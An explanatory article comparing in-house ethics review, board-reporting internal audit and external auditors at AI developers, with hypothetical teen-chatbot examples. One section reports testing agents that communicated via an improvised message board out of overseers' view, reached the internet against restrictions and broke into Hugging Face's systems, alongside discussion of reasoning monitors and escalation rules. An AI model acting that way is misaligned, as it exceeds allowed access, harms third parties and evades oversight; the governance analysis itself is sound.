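# Division of ethics oversight between internal staff and external auditors at AI developers

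## Who reviews AI systems, and what there is to divide

Ethics oversight of artificial intelligence means reviewing whether an AI system, and the way a company builds and uses it, are acceptable. It covers fairness, privacy and harm to users, as well as safety in the narrower sense, such as whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank's computers. Companies that train large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this review with their own staff. They also invite some outsiders to take part, while others test the products uninvited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders who see confidential material usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The division of work between staff and outsiders can therefore differ between companies and between models.

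### The parties

Internal reviewers are employees who assess their own company's systems. Their team may be called ethics, responsible AI, safety or alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend). *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed plan for such a team. The team would examine a product during development, compare it with the company's declared principles, and inform the decision whether to launch or abandon it.

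Raji and colleagues called this an "internal audit", which causes confusion because the phrase already had another meaning in corporate governance. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the two senses. Loosely, an internal audit is any audit whose auditor belongs to the organisation under review. Technically, it is the work of a standing team, the internal audit function, which checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of to senior managers. For example, an in-house product review checks whether a chatbot treats its users fairly, while the internal audit function checks whether the company has a sound process for finding that out and whether anyone acts on the results.

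An ethics board is a standing group, often of outsiders, that advises a company on ethical questions or, more rarely, makes binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, is a well-known similar body. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, treat the Oversight Board as one possible model for funding AI reviewers.

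An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or assesses a risk, with or without a standard to test against. One example is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. An external auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. The distinction is unclear in practice. Schuett counts METR as an auditor, while noting that METR does not see itself as one. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the company for a sustained period, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's first pilot of this arrangement, at Anthropic in March 2026.

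The vocabulary is not settled, and four papers would give four different labels to an outside firm that a developer hires to test a model. Under the definitions in *AI auditing* (2024), the firm is an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company it audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class it as external and reserve "third party" for those the company did not hire, such as journalists and regulators. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted testing second-party evaluation, while *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third party" for independent firms engaged to carry out an audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) more usefully separates who performs a review from how much they can see. An outside certifier may have the right to open internal files, while another outsider may see no more than a customer does. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain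 Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that practices called AI audits often lack independent oversight, which is a normal condition of audits in industries like aerospace.

### Five tasks

People who argue over whether insiders or outsiders should handle ethics oversight are often thinking of different jobs. Oversight includes at least five, and a company could assign each to a different party. This section illustrates them with a hypothetical developer planning a chatbot that would help teenagers with homework and chat with them.

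| Task | In the chatbot case | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixing how the chatbot must respond when a 14-year-old mentions self-harm, and how many failures per thousand test conversations are tolerable | Company, ethics board, standards body, legislature |
| Gathering evidence | Running the test conversations, reading logs, interviewing the staff who built the filters | Internal reviewers, external or embedded evaluators |
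| Judging it | Comparing, say, 12 failures per thousand with the standard, and asking whether the test conversations resembled real ones | Internal reviewers, external auditor |
| Deciding what to do | Launching, delaying, restricting the product to over-16s, withdrawing it | Management, board of directors, regulator |
| Telling the public | Publishing the failure rate, and what the testers had no chance to examine | Company, evaluator, auditor, regulator |

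The right-hand column omits the internal audit function because its role is to check that someone inside the company is doing these jobs properly, not to do them for the chatbot itself.

Gathering evidence is easy to confuse with judging it, but that distinction accounts for much of the difference between an evaluator and an auditor. A rate of twelve failures per thousand is a measurement, and whether it counts as a pass depends on a standard. If the company wrote that standard after seeing the rate, even the most careful outside measurement won't help much.

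Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what is made public and how people interpret the results. Their proposal would divide these tasks about as widely as possible. Legislators and standards bodies would write the rules but run no tests. Licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, would test systems against those rules and provide "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would then decide how to act on the findings. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions this requires do not exist yet.

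Outsiders today rarely have a say in the decision, so they rely on publicity. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a seven-stage account of auditing in which the last stage, advocacy, serves as the sanction. Auditors inform an audience, and the audience may bring about a change. The right to publish is therefore very important to a reviewer with no other means of influence.

### What each side can see and change

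The development cycle runs from planning and data through training, internal use and release to later updates. As it proceeds, outsiders tend to get a better view of the system, but acting on what they see becomes harder.

At the planning and data stage, the chatbot for teenagers exists only as a design document and a very large collection of text. An internal reviewer can read the document and sample the text, and the team can easily act on objections. It can drop a feature that nudges lonely users to keep talking after midnight, or leave out forum posts that glamorise extreme dieting. Outsiders generally don't know that the product exists, and they struggle to reconstruct this stage afterwards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders.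 They concluded that only developers can speak with authority about the origins of training data and the labour of data preparation and content moderation. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered that labour.

Some rules and proposals, however, favor giving evaluators more access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results "as appropriate" for the risk in question, so how much they must share depends heavily on how that phrase is interpreted. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for outside reports that rates each stage separately, from formulating the problem to monitoring the finished product. The lowest rating means that the reviewer had too little access to perform the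 evaluation. An outside reviewer of the chatbot would quite possibly have to give that rating for data.

Training produces checkpoints, saved versions of the model from particular moments. Insiders can compare them, notice that the chatbot became more flattering after a certain change, and undo the change. In 2020 Raji and colleagues wrote that external auditors could reach a model's outputs but not its intermediate versions or its training data. Access has since widened somewhat. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluations of the most advanced models now typically test checkpoints through an API, which accepts prompts and returns answers. A tester using the API could establish that the chatbot keeps distressed users talking instead of pointing them to help, but would normally need access to the training process to find the cause of this behavior or remove it.

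Before release, staff often use the new model themselves. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have gone through this stage. Internal use reveals little about the teenage chatbot, since the company's employees are adults. The stakes are much higher for the general-purpose model underneath it. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Insiders can cut a model's permissions the same day, but outsiders have usually been unable to observe internal use at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public release, where visible problems often lead companies to make improvements, with internal use, where no external accountability applies.

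Outsiders have traditionally become involved at release, and this can work. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety issues, which developers addressed before launch. But Kalkar and colleagues relay reports of "razor-thin" turnaround times, and a launch date limits the possible remedies. Suppose an evaluator discovers, a week before launch, that the chatbot misses the slang teenagers use for self-harm. The company probably has time to add a filter but not to retrain the model, and its own staff would have to argue for a delay.

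After release, the positions partly reverse. Teenagers, parents, teachers and reporters now have conversations with the chatbot that no tester thought of, and *FLARE-AI* therefore argues for letting users and independent researchers report flaws. But only the company has the logs needed to tell whether a bad conversation is one in a hundred or one in a million. Outsiders also find problems late at this stage, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that audits after deployment can delay remedies while the harm spreads.

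Updates then require a new review. If the company gives the chatbot a memory of past conversations in the spring, a clean result from the autumn no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to one version and one use, so a pass for the homework helper would not apply to the same model sold as a companion.

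### Why neither side gets the whole job

Brundage and colleagues note that a company's statements may draw on inside access but lack credibility because of conflicts of interest, while third parties may be free of those conflicts but lack the access to assess the risk. An internal reviewer of a chatbot knows which filters engineers switched off to make it friendlier, but also answers to a manager, depends on the company for a salary and works toward a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. Even where no such pressure exists, outsiders have little means of knowing that. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, which does not help their reputation.

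Leaving all review to outsiders is difficult because developers control access to their models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Outsiders can still do good work on what they can access. Reuel and colleagues scored reports from 0 to 3 for detail on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

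That gap probably overstates how much more diligent outside evaluators are than developers. The outside sample consisted largely of peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards by people who had set out to measure social impacts, whereas the developers' sample included releases with no social-impact evaluation. The scores also reflect only what developers published, and a company may test for bias without reporting it. One developer told the interviewers that bias gets reasonable consideration but is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Still, unpublished tests cannot help a parent choose a chatbot, and outsiders cannot assess matters such as labour conditions or energy use without figures from the company.

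What reviewers look for also depends on how they define their field, and the prevailing name for it has shifted from "ethics" and "responsible AI" towards "safety" and "risk". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. "Ethics" had never been common there, so the counts show growth in safety language more than a decline in ethics language, and word counts are an imperfect guide to the work being done. Wilfley and colleagues argue that the safety frame favours technical and compliance staff and marginalises affected communities and social scientists. Governments have changed names too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks that included "social harms like bias and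 misinformation", according to The Independent. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stated in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, told the UK Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. Research shows a similar split. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that the ethics literature focuses on injustice and present harms, while the safety literature focuses on anticipating risks from more capable systems. About 95% of the papers did not engage with the tensions between the two. They also found common ground in transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A safety remit can still cover the teenage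 chatbot, since Brundage and colleagues list self-harm and addiction to AI among the risks an auditor should cover. It is more likely to omit whether the chatbot serves a teenager with a regional dialect as well as one without, and how the company treated the workers who labelled its training data.

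## The view that company staff should do most of the review

At the leading AI developers, employees already carry out the main safety assessments of new models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the companies' industry body, describes two usual stages. Employees first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument for this arrangement is that employees are better placed than outsiders to find problems and act on them, which can be true even if they are no more honest.

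### Why employees are well placed

Reviewers with direct access can connect a bad result to the decisions behind it and recommend changes to the way the company develops everything else. Raji and colleagues made this a central argument for in-house audits. If the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers agreed with users who called themselves worthless, an outside tester could document and report the replies. An employee could also look up which change to the model came just before, ask the engineer who made it what they intended, and check whether the same change went into other products.

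Employees are also present before anyone has invested much in a design. Ethics workers at technology companies interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) described good experiences with reviews at the concept stage, when their suggestions could still change a product's direction. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that some practitioners argued for early review by telling their managers that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards, when it has already hurt users and the company's reputation.

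Another argument for internal review is that it exposes less confidential information. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's safeguards. A detailed description of those safeguards could help someone get around them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants outsiders to receive only the minimum information they need, and it accepts that they will be unable to repeat some tests because the methods are commercially sensitive. Giving another employee access adds much less exposure. The Forum also notes that few outside organisations can do this work to a high standard, so a company might struggle to find outsiders to do most of its review.

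Finally, a company can act on what its staff find. In response to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took steps that an outside evaluator could only have asked for. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, staff stopped the tests soon after investigating an alert on July 19, and by July 25 the company had halted all training and use of the main model involved.

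However, that last advantage belongs to the company as a whole, and the employees who review a product often can't change it. Much of the evidence against relying on in-house review concerns this lack of authority.

### When the industry would call in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. It considers them particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, when the company is trying a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is so specialised or classified that the company lacks the necessary data or expertise. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the company's own work may be enough.

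Under this scheme, outsiders could check the company's work by rerunning its tests or by asking whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders could also review the company's reasoning from its results to its decision to release, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. The Forum would let the developer choose when to involve them and how deeply.

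In its account of outside testing, the Forum itself reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as unnoticed biases in scoring methods or results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded. Company staff can therefore miss errors in their own results. This is a weakness because the same results determine how close a model appears to be to a threshold, and so how much outside checking it gets. If employees underestimate a model, they will probably also invite less scrutiny of it.

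The Forum's report also limits this position to severe risks, and expressly excludes wider AI auditing and regulatory compliance. It contains no advice on whether an outsider should check how the chatbot treats teenagers who write in a regional dialect. For questions like that, a company has to turn to older literature on in-house ethics review.

### The in-house audit method of 2020

In-house ethics auditing as a defined procedure dates to January 2020, when Raji and colleagues published their plan. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They borrowed from industries with long traditions of record-keeping. American law, for example, requires medical device makers to keep a file showing how they designed each product and which risks they considered. AI had no comparable standard, so under the plan auditors measure a product against the company's own stated principles, such as fairness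 or privacy.

The audit has five steps, and each produces documents:

| Step | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of the company's principles; ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Product team writes the first two, auditors the others |
| Mapping | List of the people involved; overview of the system and its development; report on interviews with engineers | Auditors, with help from the product team |
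| Artifact collection | Checklist of required records; model card; datasheet | Auditors write the checklist, product team the model card and datasheet |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of ethical risks | Auditors |
| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks; summary report | Both teams write the plan, auditors the report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary consultancy whose client runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when a customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask what the smile detector is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply, but they hardly examine the system itself. The worst outcome seems to be that a customer is annoyed. Even at this step, the plan is not wholly in-house, because it calls for independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review.

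Mapping means finding out who built which part and how. The auditors interview the engineers and begin a failure analysis, a safety engineering technique in which a team lists and ranks the ways a product could go wrong. The smile detector now seems riskier, because it might fail some autistic customers or people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

In the third step, the auditors gather the existing records. A model card describes a model's performance and intended use, and a datasheet describes the data and their source. If a record is missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which suggests older customers may get worse results.

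The auditors use the failure analysis to choose test inputs that are likely to confuse the detector, and then rate each risk by how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. They find that the detector works less well for some groups and that it handles sensitive data, since a face can identify a person. In the reflection step, auditors and engineers agree on remedies. They might retrain the model on more varied faces, ask customers on screen for permission and explain how the booth stores their pictures. The company could then go ahead with the booth. Raji and colleagues also apply the same steps to a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A mistake by that tool could split up a family or leave a child in danger, and the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

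The plan specifies who writes the documents but not who must sign them. The auditors present their findings to management and the product team, and management can use the risk-reduction plan when deciding whether to launch. No rule stops the launch if the findings are bad, and no named executive has to accept the remaining risk in writing. Raji and colleagues also left open how a company should choose which products to audit and how good a result has to be. If the detector misses 5% of younger customers' smiles and 9% of older customers', the method doesn't determine whether that is close enough. They acknowledged that in-house auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and regarded such audits as one part of a larger system of checks.

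That larger system was slow to develop. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the field two years later and found that AI audits were still poorly defined. Others had difficulty verifying a company's claim to have audited a product, whoever had done the audit. Ali and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 80% of the auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

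### What ethics workers told researchers

Two interview studies from that period help explain why recommendations were not acted on. Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, just before the audit plan appeared. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven volunteered to work on it on top of their official jobs. They most often described employers that acted only after bad press or under pressure from regulators. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to be deployed. Some of those volunteers had put their careers at risk. By October 2020 some interviewees had left their organisations, though the study does not give their reasons.

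Rakova and colleagues then took their early results to a workshop at a machine learning conference. Several groups there wanted individual employees, internal committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule the veto for other reasons. The 2020 audit plan did not give its auditors this power.

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Interviewees rarely met open hostility. Product teams tended to be friendly but short of time, and often came to the ethics staff only when a model was already trained and a launch date was near, which made changes difficult or impossible. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, so an ethics worker who wanted better data or a fairness test often had to persuade one to pay for it.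 One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the team if that meant getting in the way of a launch.

They relied on tact and personal contacts to get anything done. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. These contacts did not last long at companies that kept reorganising their teams; one intern had three bosses in three months. Engineers also wanted a numerical threshold and asked whether 80% or 85% was good enough, a question the 2020 plan had left open. Andrew Smart of Google helped write both that plan and this study.

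Ali and colleagues particularly emphasise personal risk. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem came up near a launch. Interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure more. Many brought up Timnit Gebru, another author of the 2020 plan, who had left Google in a dispute later that year.

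Neither study can show how common these experiences were. Rakova and colleagues found people through personal recommendations. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, but those in the worst positions may have been the least free to talk. In one interview, a director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced there, although academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

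Recent research is more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Early studies often found no fairness testing, or found that developers discovered bias by accident. Studies after 2023 describe specialist jobs, established testing procedures and teams that look for bias while they are still defining the problem. The kind of record-keeping that Raji and colleagues wanted has become more common, and some employees' performance targets now include it. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had come to matter more in that time.

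Deng and colleagues still found too little training and uneven support from employers. Practitioners struggle to keep records up to date when models change quickly, and some worry that the paperwork is becoming a compliance exercise. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where the law already restricts discrimination, companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

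This review also deserves some caution, because five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research and most of the studies it covers rely on what practitioners told interviewers. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people in their usual working setting, and only two ran controlled experiments. A company may well have more ethics specialists and forms than in 2019 but still make the same decisions about its products.

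Even with better support, staff may have different priorities from the public. In one survey that Deng and colleagues discuss in their review, AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to put safety and privacy first. If employees set the standard for the chatbot for teenagers as well as testing it, they may, in good faith, apply priorities that the teenagers' parents don't share.

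### Two cases at OpenAI

In-house review at OpenAI worked in one case and failed in another within a few months in 2026. In September the company shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after running its own alignment tests.

OpenAI's staff tested the model before the public had access to it, and the company then held it back. This is good evidence for the view that staff should do most of the review, since an outside evaluator seems unlikely to have achieved more.

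The earlier case concerns the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe how the warnings arose. OpenAI was training and testing agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It had meant many of them to work alone and without internet access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
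| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident; the leaders in charge do not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents are communicating |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
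| July 19–20 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and connect its own agents with the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

So at least two groups of employees had noticed the message board before July 5, the first nearly six weeks earlier. The June 27 decision is perhaps more troubling, because the on-call staff had traced the activity to its source and still let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) featured that decision prominently, but the timeline in OpenAI's shorter account omits it. On July 17, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected.

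OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation of how the models behaved.

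The failure is not clear evidence for outside review, because most outside testers see a model shortly before its release, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. In late May, probably only employees or someone working alongside them could have noticed what the agents were doing. Employees did notice, as advocates of in-house review would expect, but the company failed to act on what they noticed.

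A likely reason for the difference between the two cases is that the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra informed a decision the company had to make anyway, whether to approve the release or hold it back. The team that saw the message board in late May had noticed something odd about a research model, and OpenAI's rules did not make clear enough who needed to hear about it or who could stop the work. Ethics workers had complained for years that they had no established process for getting a decision on a concern.

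The shelving is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's usual habits than it appears. It came the month after the company published its account of the breach and announced stricter alignment requirements. OpenAI had just let its models break into another firm's systems, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Outsiders cannot tell how often employees raised similar concerns about earlier models and were overruled.

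OpenAI's main organisational remedy is clearer escalation rules. In its technical report, OpenAI says it will define which model behaviours employees must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. The rules are to cover problems that employees notice as well as those that automated monitors detect. For the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a test continue after an alert of that severity. The rule's effect will depend largely on how OpenAI defines "severe", since the on-call staff in June evidently did not think their findings were serious enough. In August the company was still developing those definitions and reviewing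 how it had handled the earlier warnings.

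## The view that an internal audit team should report to the board

OpenAI's main remedy after the Hugging Face breach was clearer escalation rules, but someone still has to check that staff follow them. If only managers do that, the board will hear about failures from the people responsible for them. Some governance researchers therefore want AI developers to set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Employees would still do most of the review, but a few of them would no longer answer to the managers who want to launch.

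### The three lines

The idea comes from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, maintains the model. As Schuett describes it, the first line is the people who provide the company's products and are responsible for managing the risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the core business and tells the board how well everyone else is managing risk. External auditors and regulators add checks from outside the company.

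At the company planning the chatbot for teenagers, the first line would include the researchers who train the model and the product manager who sets the launch date. The second line would be the safety staff who set the tolerable failure rate and watch for breaches. Internal auditors would seldom need to test the chatbot themselves. They might take ten launches from the past year and check whether the safety staff saw the test results in time, whether anyone relaxed a threshold afterwards, and what happened to any objections.

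Real developers don't fit this scheme neatly. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, and so monitor themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and oversees the company's safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or challenges them. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, looks like a second line. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI responded that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An auditor who doesn't know whose job it was to challenge a launch will struggle to establish whether anyone did it properly.

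### Schuett's argument

The case for internal audit at frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, has roughly five premises:

1. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its part-time members rely on executives for information.
2. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.
3. A developer's assessments of its own models are likely to contain errors, which its staff have reasons to overlook.
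4. A team with inside access that does not answer to management could find those errors and report them to the board.
5. Frontier developers do not seem to have such a team.

Directors' dependence on executives is an old problem, and other industries deal with it by giving the board two sources of information. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how far to trust that account. Schuett gives the cautionary example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to say what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

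The premise about errors has the most AI-specific support. Developers can't test for every dangerous capability, and a model may behave differently in use than in testing. The people who interpret the results often want to release the model. Schuett adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff had a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could interview staff, attend the meetings where they discuss results, and check whether they followed the safety policy.

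It is less certain that auditors would catch the errors. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But this may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Detecting fraud also takes different skills from noticing that a test of bioweapons knowledge is too easy. Schuett concedes that few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggests that companies train auditors in AI and teach auditing to AI governance specialists.

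Schuett also concedes that senior managers can capture the auditors, since they often find informal ways to influence a formally independent team. Schuett therefore regards external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards as an important complement to internal audit. Schuett also mentions the worry that an organisation's legitimacy can depend more on being seen to have an audit than on the substance of the audit.

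Audits would also slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could plausibly have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. Schuett believes such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company, since rushed releases can be costly. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demo. This argument is reasonable for products that might embarrass the company, but it is weaker when the risk falls mostly on outsiders and a competitor is about to launch.

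Schuett also proposes that the team serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might think a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead might threaten to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors don't report to the research lead, and because they work for the company, the engineer could show them confidential material without leaking it. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

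### Four design choices

Schuett did not work out how a developer should set up the team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine four choices: which risks the team covers, who staffs it, how often it audits and what it may access. Their analysis draws on auditing standards and other industries, so it is better evidence about the trade-offs than about how well any arrangement would work at an AI developer.

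Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the model tests, for example, whether its filters block dangerous answers. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date as people find new ways around the filters. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, monitoring, incident response and the like. Its findings stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. But it can only show whether the company would notice an attack on the filters, not how often such attacks succeed.

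Auditing how decisions are made, such as who can approve a launch or overrule an objection, is the cheapest option, but good paperwork can hide bad practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face breach supports starting with the systems around the model, since an audit of the model's filters would probably have missed both the unused monitors and the unclear escalation rules.

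A company can staff its internal audit team with employees or hire an outside firm. Employees learn how the company works, can follow up on repairs for years and keep sensitive material inside its security systems. Outsiders may still dismiss their work as the company checking itself, and auditors who come from the safety team may end up reviewing controls they helped to design unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share secrets with it, and it may want to sell the company consulting as well. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an employee heads the function and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. This requires clear rules about who is responsible for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced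 team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from safety work. The paper therefore suggests annual audits for decision-making, extra audits after serious incidents, and automated checks on systems that change quickly. It also describes rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had begun one when staff first saw the agents' message board in late May, it would have finished around the time of the breach or shortly after. Auditors can test warning systems in advance, but they work too slowly to replace them.

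**Access.** Professional standards say that internal auditors should see whatever they need. At an AI developer that could include the model's weights, which would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types, and the security risk generally rises from the first to the last:

| Type | Example for the teenage chatbot | What auditors lose without it |
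|---|---|---|
| Structural | A chart of who can approve a launch | A sound basis for planning the audit |
| Procedural | The written method for testing replies about self-harm | The ability to judge whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Staff interviews and records of past incidents | Evidence that staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, test results and model weights | Direct evidence about the model, and much of the evidence about its systems |

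Secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions can make riskier access safer. Gomez and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that received limited access to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still withholds technical evidence, they want its auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

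### A counterpart for outside reviewers

An internal audit team could also make outside reviews more useful. The profession's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with external reviewers and consider relying on their work. Schuett warns that without coordination, directors can tire of overlapping reports and still miss a gap. For example, they might believe the company's safety framework works, unaware that staff never put parts of it into practice. Schuett recommends that reviewers use the same terms and thresholds, exchange results and, where appropriate, submit one integrated report.

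Suppose an outside evaluator finds that the chatbot misses teenagers' slang for self-harm. The head of internal audit could record the finding, get a named manager to accept a deadline, arrange a retest and tell the board if the deadline passes. Gomez and colleagues count such follow-up on auditors' own findings among the strengths of in-house auditors, but the same routine could cover an outsider's findings. That would address a common complaint, since most of the AI auditors in the 2022 survey had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

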